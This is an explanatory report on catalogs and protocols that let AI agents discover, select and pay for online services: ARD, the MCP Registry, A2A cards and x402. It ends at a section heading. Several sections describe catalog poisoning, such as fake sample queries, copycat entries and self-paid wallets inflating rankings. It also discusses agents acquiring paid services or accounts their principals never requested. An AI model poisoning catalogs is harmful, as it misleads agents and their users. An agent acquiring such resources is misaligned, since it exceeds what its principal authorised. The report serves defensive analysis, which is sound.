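# Machine-readable service catalogs that let AI agents find and acquire resources themselves

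## What service catalogs for AI agents are and why they are being built

A service catalog for AI agents is a machine-readable list of online services that records what each one does, who offers it and how a program can reach it. Programmers have long had lists like this, but the newer ones are for AI agents, which can consult them in the middle of a task, pick a service that nobody installed for them and start using it, sometimes paying for it. In the summer of 2026, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face launched a common format for such catalogs, the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD). Other groups have written protocols that let agents pay for what they find. It is still unclear how far this kind of search widens what an agent can obtain without anyone having planned it, and how easily someone can corrupt a catalog so that agents pick a harmful service.

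### Agents, tool calls and the context window

An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call outside software to carry out a task. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts through its tools, reads the results and revises the plan. A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls. The model writes a short structured snippet that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and the program around the model recognises the snippet, runs the tool and feeds the result back as text. The model can often use a new tool without special training if the prompt includes a description of it.

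Those descriptions take up room in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once, which also has to hold the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of an agent connected to five common workplace services, whose tool definitions can use about 55,000 tokens before any work begins. Anthropic also reports that its Claude models get worse at picking the right tool once they have more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

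According to Anthropic's *Tool search*, 50 tools can take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens with Anthropic's own models, or 200 to 400 each. At that rate, 100,000 tools would need 20 to 40 million tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given request. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* puts the number of tools already available in the hundreds of thousands.

A model can save space in its context window by searching for tools as it needs them. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search function and perhaps a few frequently used tools. When it needs something else, it sends a query and by default gets back at most five matches. Only those are loaded into the context window, which Anthropic says typically saves more than 85 percent of the space. But a developer still has to supply every tool on the list, up to 10,000 of them, so the search doesn't give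 the agent access to anything new. With runtime discovery, the agent searches a catalog that other people fill, so during a task it can find services that no one installed for it beforehand.

### What the catalogs list

Many catalog entries are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created. An agent connected to such a server can request its list of tools and call any of them. The protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly widespread. Its documentation uses the word "discovery" for asking a known server what tools it has. Catalogs address the separate problem of finding the server.

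Other entries are whole agents. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. It lets one agent hand a job to another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its own domain that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, stresses that the other agent is opaque. The caller sees the card and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's model, memory or tools, so it has to judge that agent largely by the agent's own description.

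Catalogs can also list skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to an update to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The Agent Skills documentation says that an agent first sees only names and descriptions, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and then follows them, running the bundled code if necessary. Loading a stranger's skill therefore puts the stranger's instructions into the agent's context and may also put the stranger's code on the user's machine.

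### From a missing tool to a forecast

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to move Saturday's outdoor lunch in New York indoors. The agent can read the calendar and send email, but it has no source of weather data. It has to find weather services, choose one, get access to it and use it.

To find a service, the agent sends a query such as "weekend weather forecast for a US city" to a registry, a running service that stores or indexes catalog entries and answers queries about them. The entries come from manifests, the files in which publishers describe their own services. A registry can match entries to a query by words, meaning or both. Keyword search gives an entry a higher score when it contains the words of the query. The most common formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length, so that a long entry does not rank higher just because it contains more words. Keyword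 search is fast and predictable, but it would miss a service described as "hourly precipitation outlook", because that description shares no words with the query.

Embedding search handles that case. A model trained on large amounts of text converts each description into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The registry converts the query in the same way and returns the entries whose lists are most similar to the query's, usually measured by the angle between them as vectors. "Precipitation outlook" then gets a list close to that of "weather forecast", but an archive of historical rainfall might too, even though it can't provide a forecast for Saturday.

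Both methods rank text that publishers wrote about themselves, and neither tests whether a service works or is honest. Anthropic advises developers to use the words in which users describe their tasks, and Ghumare compares the examples on an agent card to product copy. This advice is sensible, but dishonest publishers can use it just as effectively. Catalog poisoning means adding or altering entries so that agents choose or trust a harmful service. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), a proposal then at version 0.91, recommends that search services also use other signals, including the publisher's identity and patterns of use. Those are probably harder to fake than a paragraph of text, though people do fake them.

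The agent then picks one service from the candidates returned to it, a step called tool selection. It may have five weather services to choose from and little information beyond their descriptions. MCP lets a server attach notes about how a tool behaves, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, requires the agent's software to treat these notes as untrusted unless the server is trusted. An agent that has just found the server has no obvious basis for trusting it.

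If the forecast is free and public, the agent may be able to use it immediately. Otherwise the service may require an account, a secret key that identifies the customer, or payment. A protocol called x402, for instance, lets a program pay for a single web request, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. Whether the agent can meet these requirements depends on what it already has, such as a wallet, a saved card, or just an email address it can register with.

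Using the service is the easy part. In the MCP documentation's example, the agent's software calls a tool named get_weather with "New York" as the location, and the server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The agent can call a forecast tool the same way to answer the question about lunch.

### Where a person decides

Today people usually take the first three steps themselves, in advance. The ARD project's *Introduction* describes a user, developer or IT administrator finding a tool, judging whether it is useful and trustworthy, connecting it and keeping the connection working. In effect, they decide which tool the agent will use when they install it. For the forecast, someone would have compared a few weather services beforehand, perhaps read the terms, and entered a key. With runtime discovery, the agent can do all of this in seconds, and the user may never learn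 that there were alternatives.

A person can still step in when the agent calls a service. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, and its *Quickstart* tutorial describes tools as functions the model calls "with user approval". But developers may depart from that recommendation, strong as it is, and the documentation leaves the form of user interaction open. Approval is also a weaker safeguard than it was when people installed services themselves and so knew something about them, because a person asked to approve a call to a service the agent has just found knows only its name and what its publisher wrote.

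Using service catalogs doesn't require removing people from the process. The *Introduction* lets system designers decide what to search, when to search and what to do with the results. A company could let its agents search freely and still require a person to approve each new service.

### An earlier attempt

Public directories of services for software to use are older than language models. eWeek's *Web services registry open for business* compared the registry of the UDDI project (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), announced in 2000, to a yellow pages for web services. It quoted Toufic Boubez, a co-author of the UDDI specification, who already imagined systems assembled from services at run time. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public registry on 12 January 2006. Their notice, archived as OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, presents the closure as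 a success, saying the registry was meant to prove that the specifications worked and had done so over five years with more than 50,000 entries. Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* noted that people had long questioned how successful the registry was. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on the company's developer blog, called it a tragedy of the commons, because anyone could publish, nobody checked quality or removed dead entries, and there was no direct funding for either task. Both accounts can be true, since the technology could work while the entries became unreliable. Language models handle untidy descriptions much better than the software of 2005 did, but checking the entries still requires funding.

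### What people expect from discovery

The companies behind ARD argue for open search across many publishers. Microsoft compares today's agents to early web users who visited only the sites in their bookmarks. Hand-edited directories could not keep up with the web, but search engines could. On this view, an agent should be able to use a tool that a stranger across the world published last week. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* adds that registries already exist, but each stays within its own ecosystem, so an agent investigating a system failure cannot easily use tools from several of them. The web analogy seems right about scale, but it is weaker on safety, because a person reads search results before acting on them, while an agent may act on them immediately.

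Many organizations would rather have a short list that someone has approved. Srinivas Krishnan, a Google Cloud engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Google and Industry Partners Announce Agentic Resource Discovery Specification for AI Agents*, argues that inside a company, finding something that works is not enough, and that security and identity have to be part of the design. Approved lists can work with ARD. GitHub's agent finder, which launched together with ARD, searches either a catalog that GitHub curates or a company's private registry. Microsoft itself observes that whoever runs the discovery service controls the set of answers. Security teams will like that control, but small publishers may not. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that control over how agents find services also affects which services they can find easily, or at all. David Mooter, a Forrester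 analyst she interviewed, called the rush of competing protocols a "land grab".

Others doubt that much of this will get used. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) checked 37,751 reachable web domains, drawn mostly from a catalog of companies that offer programming interfaces, and by 31 July 2026 had found nine publishers with an ARD manifest. No agent software queried an ARD registry unless a developer had connected it by hand. That was only nine weeks after the first draft, so it is weak evidence of where adoption will end up. A stronger doubt is that agents will buy very little even where they can, because a handful of tools, installed once, covers most of what people ask for. Counting manifests cannot settle that, and commenters cited by InfoQ expected the answer to depend on how good the tools are and what access costs.

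Security researchers worry about what happens when discovery succeeds. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that each new capability of an agent also gives attackers a new way to attack, and that an open network of agents must handle the discovery and vetting of resources correctly. Agent Community's *ARD finds AID proves* warns that a ranked result "feels authoritative" and that people may mistake it for evidence of trust. The point holds even though the group has a stake in the argument, since it backs a different discovery specification.

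A second worry, which does not require an attacker, is unplanned acquisition. This happens when an agent obtains money, compute, accounts, credentials or services that its principal, the person or organization it acts for, neither requested nor foresaw. The agent in the lunch example might sign its user up for a paid weather subscription because that was the quickest way to get an answer. Until now, the short list of installed tools has limited such behaviour more or less by accident, and a searchable catalog with payment attached loosens that limit. The main counterargument is that an agent with a web browser can already search for services and fill in sign-up forms, so a catalog might make acquisition faster and cheaper without making anything new possible. How strong this counterargument is is an empirical question.

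### Kinds of evidence

Specifications define what software must do to comply and what developers can choose, but they don't show how running software behaves. API Evangelist found nine ARD publishers, none of which complied fully.

Measurements of live catalogs and payment records show what exists and how much money moves, which makes them good for identifying exaggerated claims about adoption. They are much less useful for explaining why a payment was made, because a payment record rarely shows whether an agent chose the service, a developer hard-coded it, or someone was testing their own product.

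Controlled tests and attacks come closest to showing cause and effect. A researcher can change one catalog entry, hold everything else fixed and count how often agents switch to it. The resulting rate applies only to the models, prompts and mix of candidates in that experiment, and it can change substantially when any of them changes. For example, an attack that works nine times in ten against an agent tested on its own may fail against a product that checks publishers first.

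Incidents prove that something can happen outside the laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. People report only the cases they notice, and they may have no reason to check on an agent that quietly opened an account and then finished its task.

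## What the discovery specifications prescribe

When Google announced ARD on 17 June 2026, it listed three questions that an agent has to answer before it uses a service: where the right service is, which one to use, and how to check that connecting is safe. Zuplo (2026), which sells API gateways, repeats them in its guide for publishers. The ARD specification covers the first question in detail, leaves most of the second to whoever runs the search, and makes its safety checks largely optional. The official registry for MCP servers and the agent cards of A2A divide the work differently but leave a similar gap, and an agent can still run if it skips every check in these documents.

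### ARD's versions

*Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) sets out ARD's fields and search interface in version 0.5, dated 28 May 2026. By 26 August, *ARD Specification* had reached v0.91. It describes the change as a repositioning and states that existing manifests will remain valid. Both versions have the same main parts, but several names differ, so software that looks for an old name can miss the new one.

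| | v0.5 (May 2026) | v0.91 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the manifest file | ai-catalog.json | ard.json |
| Start of each identifier | urn:ai: | urn:air: |
| Format of an entry | JSON | JSON-LD, with older entries still valid |
| Usual type for an MCP server | application/mcp-server+json | application/mcp-server-card+json |

The project changed the prefix before v0.91 so that the identifiers would be formally valid. Two early publishers, DataRobot and Opus, kept the old prefix and so failed API Evangelist's conformance check. API Evangelist blames the project's documentation for this, since there was no tagged release and four of the project's documents gave conflicting version numbers.

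The details may change again. According to *ard-publish*, an independent tool for writing manifests, ARD has also been available as three Internet-Drafts since 30 October 2026. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes many of the internet's protocols, and anyone can submit one. The drafts keep the same file in the same place but give it its own media type, application/ard+json. A client that follows them may ignore a manifest served as anything else. Publishers who follow Zuplo's guide to v0.91 will serve the file as ordinary application/json, so some newer clients could ignore it.

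### Writing an entry

An ARD manifest is a text file that a publisher puts on its own domain, in the .well-known folder that web standards reserve for such files, so software that knows the domain can work out the file's address. The file must be readable without a login and is written in JSON, a common format of named fields and values.

Suppose a small company with the made-up domain weather.example runs an MCP server that gives forecasts. Its entry might look like this under v0.91:

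| Field | What it holds | Value in this entry |
|---|---|---|
| identifier | A lasting name built on the publisher's domain | urn:air:weather.example:mcp:forecast |
| displayName | A name for people to read | City Forecasts |
| type | The kind of document the entry points to | application/mcp-server-card+json |
| url | Where that document is | The address of the server's card on weather.example |
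| description | A short summary | Hourly precipitation outlook for US cities |
| capabilities | The tools on offer | get_forecast |
| representativeQueries | Requests the service should match | "will it rain in New York on Saturday"; "weekend forecast for Chicago" |

Version 0.5 requires only an identifier, a display name, a type, and either a url field or a data field that contains the whole document. The description is optional. The draft's example for a solo developer uses a field called "inline" instead of url or data, a sign that the text was unfinished.

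In v0.91 an entry is also a node in JSON-LD, which links field names to published definitions. Fields without such a link take ARD's standard meanings, and a publisher who needs more terms can borrow them from another vocabulary without waiting for a new version of ARD.

None of the fields in the table covers logging in or paying. ARD leaves login to the service's own protocol. A publisher may add a price using Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, but v0.5 doesn't require one. An agent can therefore find a suitable service through ARD and not learn until it connects that it needs an account or has to pay. The x402 Bazaar, a catalog built around payment, does list prices.

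The specification does not limit what an entry can point to. The examples in v0.5 include agents, MCP servers, a dataset, a nested catalog and an entire registry. A single company's manifest may therefore give an agent the address of another search service, through which it can acquire resources from many more publishers.

### Sample queries

The representativeQueries field probably influences search results more than any other. Publishers should supply two to five requests in ordinary language, which registries use to build the embeddings by which they rank entries. This helps City Forecasts, for example, because one of its sample queries is much closer to a request for a weekend weather forecast than its description is.

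*ard-publish* warns that no search will return an entry that lacks sample queries. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since a registry could embed the description instead, but it shows how *ard-publish* expects registries to behave. One of its examples replaces "enterprise document intelligence" with a request for the invoice total from a PDF.

Publishers write their own sample queries, so in effect they list the searches in which they want to appear. Zuplo tells them to leave the field out if they can't give truthful examples, but v0.5 doesn't require a registry to test whether a service can do what its sample queries describe. The checking command in *ard-publish* also shows publishers which competitors rank above them for their own queries. This helps honest developers fix vague entries, but someone poisoning a catalog can also use it to check whether the attack is working.

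### From manifest to index

Besides the fixed address, v0.5 lets publishers help registries find a manifest by advertising it in robots.txt (where websites leave instructions for crawlers), in a tag on a web page, or in the domain's DNS records, which software uses to look up where a domain is hosted. Every registry must be able to crawl the web for manifests, and may also scan code repositories and package registries.

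Services take time to become discoverable after publication, and some may never be, although Bu and colleagues describe them as discoverable immediately. Zuplo points out that hosting a manifest doesn't guarantee a place in any index. According to *ard-publish*, registries choose which domains to crawl, and one public registry works through a list of the top 100,000, so a small weather company might never be indexed.

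A publisher could instead submit its domain through the tool. The registry then fetches the manifest from that domain, so nobody can use a submission to list something the domain doesn't publish. If the fetch fails, the registry keeps trying for about two and a half days. Publishers can also submit an MCP server that has no manifest, and the registry connects to it and indexes the tools it reports. This check helps keep out dead entries, which were a problem in the UDDI registry, but it does little against malicious ones, because a malicious server can also respond.

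Website owners may soon publish manifests whether or not agents read them. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* that Google had added an ARD audit to version 13.5 of Lighthouse, its tool for checking web pages. The audit is due to appear in Chrome's developer tools and in PageSpeed Insights, which many site owners consult. If they respond by publishing manifests, the number of manifests will grow faster than agents' use of them.

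### A search and its reply

An agent searches by sending a request to a registry's /search address with POST, the web's standard method for submitting data. According to API Evangelist's summary of v0.9, this is the only function that a registry must offer. For the outdoor lunch in New York, the request might be:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "weekend weather forecast for a US city",
    "filter": {
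      "type": ["application/mcp-server-card+json"]
    }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

A request must include the text, but the filter is optional. Here the filter limits results to MCP servers, and pageSize limits the reply to five results, where the default is ten and the maximum 100. An entry must meet the conditions on every field in the filter, but when a field has several values, the entry needs to match only one of them. The *ard-publish* page reports three spellings of the type for MCP servers in circulation. Registries that don't reconcile them silently drop entries with the wrong one, so City Forecasts could be missing from the results even if it suited the request perfectly.

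Version 0.5 lets the registry's operator choose how to compare the text with its entries. It suggests having a language model first turn the request into a list of requirements, or using embeddings. The reply contains the matching entries, each with a score from 0 to 100 and the address of the registry that supplied it. For example, City Forecasts might get 95 and an archive of historical rainfall 88. The agent picks one and connects to it through the service's own protocol, without further use of ARD.

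Registries may also count matching entries by category, such as MCP servers or agents, and let people browse the list without any ranking. A registry can also present its search function as an MCP tool. An agent that already uses MCP could then search for new services the same way it calls its installed ones, and a developer would need to add very little.

### The relevance score

Bu and colleagues state that the score measures only how well an entry fits the request. They forbid agent software to treat the score, or the cutoff below which a registry omits entries, as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. API Evangelist found that v0.9 still contains the ban on treating the score as a measure of trust.

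City Forecasts' score of 95 means that the publisher's text resembles the user's request. A registry that ranks on text alone would also give 95 to a malicious copy with the same description and sample queries, and it would rank the copy above the original if the copy's sample queries were better. The registry would be following the specification in both cases.

This rule is easy to break by accident. A language model choosing from the list may see the scores next to the names, and nothing in the protocol stops it from treating a score of 95 as a recommendation. Developers could remove the scores first, but the order of the results would still convey much of the same information. Checking the publisher separately is a more practical safeguard. AgentFinder's *How agents search*, documentation from before the launch, requires the client to verify the publisher's credentials, starting with the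 domain in the entry's identifier, before it connects to anything.

### Federation and referrals

Registries can pass requests to one another, which is called federation. The agent's software chooses one of three settings. With "auto", the default, the registry queries other registries and merges their results with its own. With "referrals", it returns its own results plus the addresses of other registries, and the agent decides which to try. With "none", it searches only its own index.

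Bu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to book a flight to Tokyo and file the expense report. The user's agent queries its company's registry, which returns an internal expense agent and some referrals. The agent follows a referral to a public registry, finds a flight-booking agent there and can then use both agents. As described, it doesn't verify the booking agent or ask a person whether to use it, though the example is only a sketch and a developer could add either step. This is probably the passage in the specification most relevant to unplanned acquisition, because the search starts in the company's own registry and ends outside it.

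By default, the agent receives one merged list, and only a field on each result shows which registry supplied it. Each registry calculates its own scores and v0.5 defines no common scale, so a result scored 95 by one registry may be worse than one scored 88 by another. Federation may also send the request text to registries the user has never heard of, which is a problem if the text mentions a client or an unreleased product.

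### Identity and attestations

Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, described ARD as a specification for how agents find and verify tools. Verification depends first on the identifier, which contains the publisher's domain. A registry or client should require cryptographic proof that the service belongs to that domain, and reject the entry if the service can't provide it. For example, it should reject a stranger's tax agent whose identifier begins with google.com. The domain name system already gives each domain to one owner, so no central committee has to assign names.

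But the proof belongs in an object called trustManifest, which is optional. In another example in v0.5, a developer called Alice lists two tools in a manifest on her GitHub Pages site, under identifiers that begin with hf.co and github.com. She owns neither domain and includes no trustManifest. A strict registry would reject the specification's own example, and a lenient one would need some other way of knowing that the accounts are hers. The August version has a separate section on binding entries to publishers.

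When a trustManifest is present, it must contain a cryptographic identity. This can be a web domain, a decentralized identifier (DID) or an identifier under SPIFFE, a standard for giving running software an identity that other software can check. The publisher can also add attestations, which are claims with links to supporting documents, provenance records of what the service derives from, and a signature over the trustManifest.

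The usual attestation in the v0.5 examples is SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on how well a company's security controls worked over a period. A client can restrict its search to entries that list one, but the filter only compares values in the entry, and v0.5 doesn't require the registry to open the report first. It also makes optional the digest, a short fingerprint of a document that changes if anyone edits it. Without a digest, a publisher can swap the report after a client has checked it.

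Some claims rest only on the publisher's word. In its live manifest, the digital-publishing company publica.la states that every resource listed is read-only and cites its own policy page as evidence. There is no reason to doubt this, and the stakes are low for a public website, but a dishonest publisher could make the same claim and write a similar policy page.

specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes how a client checks a signature. The client fetches the publisher's public keys from the address in the identity field, puts the signed text into a standard form without the signature itself, and tests the signature against the right key. The harder question, according to the guide, is whether someone who could alter the catalog could also alter the content at the identity address. If so, an intruder can replace both the manifest and the keys, and the check will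 still succeed. Keeping the keys on a separate system avoids this but creates more work for the publisher.

As worded, v0.5's signature covers only the content of the trustManifest, so someone could change the description, address and sample queries beside it in the entry without making the signature invalid. A registry that fetches a fresh manifest from the publisher's domain would be less exposed to this than one that accepts copies from other registries.

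Work on identity is moving quickly. According to Google's launch post, its Agent Identity product will verify trust manifests. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the foundation took on the Agent Name Service, a DNS-based standard for agent identity. Such systems make it harder to impersonate an established publisher, but they do much less about a dishonest publisher who registers a new domain, proves ownership of it and passes every identity check under its own name.

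### The official MCP Registry

The MCP project's own registry is older than ARD and narrower, listing only publicly available MCP servers. The maintainers opened it as a preview on 8 September 2025 and warned that they might reset its data or make changes that broke other people's software. On 24 October 2025 they froze version 0.1 of its interface so that developers could build on it, with a general release still to come. The preview's rules emphasize proving who owns a name more than ARD v0.5 does.

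Publishers describe a server in a file called server.json, which gives the server's name, a short description, the version and at least one way to reach it. One way is a package that the user's machine downloads from a public source such as npm or PyPI and then runs. The other is a remote address where the server is already running. The registry stores only these details, not the server's code.

Server names begin with a reversed domain, so the forecast company's server might be called example.weather/forecast. To publish under that name, the company must prove it controls weather.example. It puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs its login with the matching private key. Developers without a domain can log in through GitHub and use a name that starts with io.github and their username.

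The registry also checks that a package belongs with its entry, which stops a publisher from claiming somebody else's package. An npm package must include the server's registered name in its metadata, and a PyPI package must include it in its readme. The registry has no such check for remote servers, so a publisher can list an address without proving control of it. An entry under a verified name could therefore send agents to a server that somebody else runs.

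The registry also doesn't inspect code or test how a server behaves. According to its documentation, it leaves security scanning to the package sources and to other registries that reuse its list. Its moderation policy is deliberately permissive. The maintainers remove malware, spam and illegal content, but they leave up servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. A listing is therefore very weak evidence of a server's quality, though the policy may be reasonable for a volunteer project that can't review every submission.

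When the maintainers remove an entry, they normally mark it as deleted and keep the record visible, because they expect most agents to use downstream registries. These registries copy the official list at regular intervals and can add ratings and security scans or select which entries to list. If the maintainers erased an entry completely, a downstream registry might miss the deletion and could keep offering the entry. Even when an entry is marked as deleted, users of a downstream registry are protected only after it copies the change.

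### A2A agent cards

An A2A agent card is closer to a single catalog entry than to a catalog. A version 1.0 card gives the agent's name, version, provider, address and login methods, and the protocols through which other agents can reach it. It also lists the agent's skills, meaning the kinds of job it takes on rather than packages of instructions. Each skill has a description and tags, and can include example requests that serve much the same purpose as ARD's sample queries.

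The card's fixed address makes it easy to fetch once the caller knows the domain. But as Jimenez (2026) notes in an Internet-Draft from May, the caller has to know the agent's address before it can learn what the agent offers. The A2A documentation suggests curated registries as one solution, but it doesn't define a standard way to search them. ARD can fill that gap, because an ARD entry can point to an agent card just as it can point to an MCP server's description.

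Jimenez describes an existing kind of directory in which each registration has a set lifetime. This would suit agents, many of which have no fixed address. If a publisher disappeared, its entries would expire without anyone having to remove them.

A2A also lets a publisher sign its card, though signing is optional, as in ARD. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the key holder signed it, and a registry can copy the signature along with the card. The signature doesn't show that the agent can do the jobs it lists, or that it will handle a customer's data as the customer would like.

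### Who controls the answers

ARD has no central catalog. According to the project's home page, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, each search service sets its own policies for trust, ranking and access. The same format can therefore support an index of everything a service's operator can crawl or a list of twenty approved tools. What an agent is exposed to depends heavily on which search service its developer connects.

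| Catalog | What can get in | Who controls the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open ARD index | Any manifest that the operator crawls or accepts | The operator, through its choice of domains and its ranking |
| Official MCP Registry | Public MCP servers whose publishers have proved they own the name | Mostly the downstream registries that copy and rank the list |
| GitHub's agent finder | Entries in GitHub's curated catalog or in a company's private registry | GitHub or the company |
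| Hugging Face's Discover tool | Resources in Hugging Face's index | Hugging Face |
| Company registry | Services that the company has approved | The company's administrators |

Open indexes suit small publishers better, because they can write a manifest without anyone's permission. They also give users with unusual tasks the best chance of a match. But they accept unknown publishers by design, so the registry or the agent has to do the checks that a person would once have done before installing a tool. Openness is a matter of degree, since an operator that crawls only popular domains is selecting entries even if no one reviews them individually.

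Someone has at least decided that each entry in a curated catalog belongs there. iMasters' *GitHub e o padrão ARD para descoberta de agentes de IA* (2026) presents ARD as a remedy for fragmented catalogs, but operators who share a format still choose what their catalogs contain. The sample output of *ard-publish* shows a domain that two of five public registries return and GitHub's agent finder does not, so the tool's makers evidently consider such disagreement normal. Hugging Face lets anyone with an account upload software to its main site, but it also controls which results Discover returns for a query.

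Curation also has a weakness, because approval covers only what the reviewer saw. An ARD entry usually links to a document on the publisher's domain, and v0.5 doesn't require a digest of that document. A remote MCP server can likewise change its tools without changing its address. To keep an approval meaningful, curators would have to repeat their checks or pin each approved entry to a particular version.

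Companies have practical reasons for running a registry besides security. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a post on Amazon's registry product, AWS Agent Registry, points out that connecting a service to one AI client doesn't make it available in another. With a shared registry, administrators can approve a service once and let every client find it. They can also see in one place what the company's agents can reach.

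Whether that list limits agents depends on how the company handles federation. Google says its Agent Platform will let organizations connect their internal registries to the wider network, and under v0.5 federation defaults to "auto" if an agent doesn't set it. An administrator who wants agents to use only approved services therefore has to keep the internal registry from querying outside ones. The administrator also has to block the agents from querying public registries directly, because ARD doesn't prevent an agent with ordinary internet access from doing so.

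## What the payment and checkout protocols prescribe

After finding a service, an agent may still have to log in or pay. With x402, the agent needs only a wallet with money in it. It can buy from a service it found seconds earlier, and no step in the exchange requires a person's approval. The protocols for ordinary shopping usually have the buyer either approve the purchase or set limits on it beforehand.

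### An x402 payment, step by step

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402 means "Payment Required", and websites had hardly ever used it. Coinbase revived it in May 2025 so that programs could pay for what they request, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study of x402 by Ling, Chen and colleagues.

Suppose City Forecasts, the made-up weather service from the ARD example, charges $0.001 for each forecast. That is also the price of a weather request in x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, a page of the protocol's documentation. The purchase then goes like this:

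1. The agent requests the forecast without paying.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price list. Each option names a token, a blockchain, an amount and the seller's address. Here the amount is 1,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin worth about a dollar. One unit is a millionth of a USDC, so 1,000 units make $0.001.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The signature covers the seller's address, the amount, an expiry time and a one-time number, which is meant to stop anyone from using the payment twice.
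4. The server sends the payment to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature and confirms that the wallet holds enough money.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, which moves the 1,000 units to the seller. This is called settlement.
6. The server delivers the forecast.

Nobody can raise the price or redirect the money along the way, because either change would invalidate the signature. At 1,000 forecasts per dollar, an agent that checked the weather every hour for 30 days would make 720 payments and spend 72 cents.

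Some sellers can't state a price in advance. The cost of AI-generated text, for example, depends on its length. For these cases x402 has a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer signs a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards.

Circle, which issues USDC, describes the payment itself as the authentication, since the buyer needs no account and no key from the seller. The human decision comes earlier, when someone funds the wallet and lets the agent's software sign with it. x402's tutorial for buyers includes sample code that fetches a list of services, keeps those priced under $0.10, and pays for the first one. According to Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, the company's catalog returns its full list newest first, so an agent running the tutorial code there would buy from the newest cheap listing, regardless of who published it.

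That leaves spending limits as the main protection. With Circle's agent wallets, a person has to supply a one-time code to change the limits, although this may not help much if the code arrives by email and the agent can read email. An agent with a limit of $0.10 per payment can still spend $100 in 1,000 payments, so a limit on the total is safer. Neither kind of limit restricts what the agent buys. Circle warns that agents' payments may go through without real-time human review, and it makes users responsible for the risks.

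### How the Bazaar lists and ranks services

The Bazaar is x402's service catalog. Its format is open, so any facilitator can run one, and both Coinbase and a company called PayAI do. To get listed in Coinbase's version, sellers add a machine-readable description of the service to their own server instead of registering. Coinbase lists the service after settling the first payment for it. A seller could make that payment from its own wallet, so getting listed may cost as little as a tenth of a cent.

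Coinbase hides a service that has had buyers before but none in the past 30 days. This removes many dead entries, but it works less well against a seller who wants to keep a useless listing visible, since one small payment a month should be enough.

Anyone can search the catalog without an account. A query can run to 400 characters, with filters for the maximum price, the blockchain and the seller's address, among others, and it returns at most 20 services. Coinbase orders them by combining two scores. One measures relevance, using both keyword and embedding search. The other, which Coinbase calls quality, draws mostly on payment history:

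- how many distinct buyers the service had in the past 30 days
- how many successful payments it received in that time
- how recently anyone used it
- how complete its description is, including its inputs, outputs and examples

Coinbase recalculates the payment figures every six hours and may change the weights. According to Coinbase's August 2026 documentation, each result shows how many calls and distinct payers it had over 30 days and the date of its last call. An agent can therefore check these figures instead of relying on the order of the results.

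A service with hundreds of buyers in its payment history probably does something useful, which an agent can't learn from ARD's relevance score. But each "buyer" is a wallet, and one person can create many wallets. A seller could pay its own service ten times from each of 100 wallets. At City Forecasts' price, that would total $1, and the seller would get it back apart from any fees. Payments also count whether or not the buyer was satisfied, so a service that takes the money and returns nonsense gets the same credit as one that works, at least until buyers stop coming.

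Coinbase also offers the Bazaar as an MCP server, with one tool that searches for services and another that pays for a service and calls it. A developer can give an agent access to the whole catalog by connecting this one server and a funded wallet.

Circle's Agent Marketplace also lists x402 services, but people decide which ones to include. According to Circle's *Get listed*, sellers submit their web address, a technical description and the wallet that will receive the money. Staff review each submission by hand and screen the wallet against sanctions lists. After approval, Circle keeps screening the wallet and checking that the service responds. Its documentation listed more than 600 services in July 2026, while The Paypers' *Circle launches agent discovery layer for USDC payments* gives more than 900 endpoints. These figures may well be consistent, since one service can have several endpoints.

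The review makes it harder to flood the catalog with fake listings, but it is much less useful for judging whether a service's answers are right. Circle doesn't guarantee the performance of any service. It plans to automate submissions, which could make its marketplace more like the Bazaar.

### When the seller delivers before the money arrives

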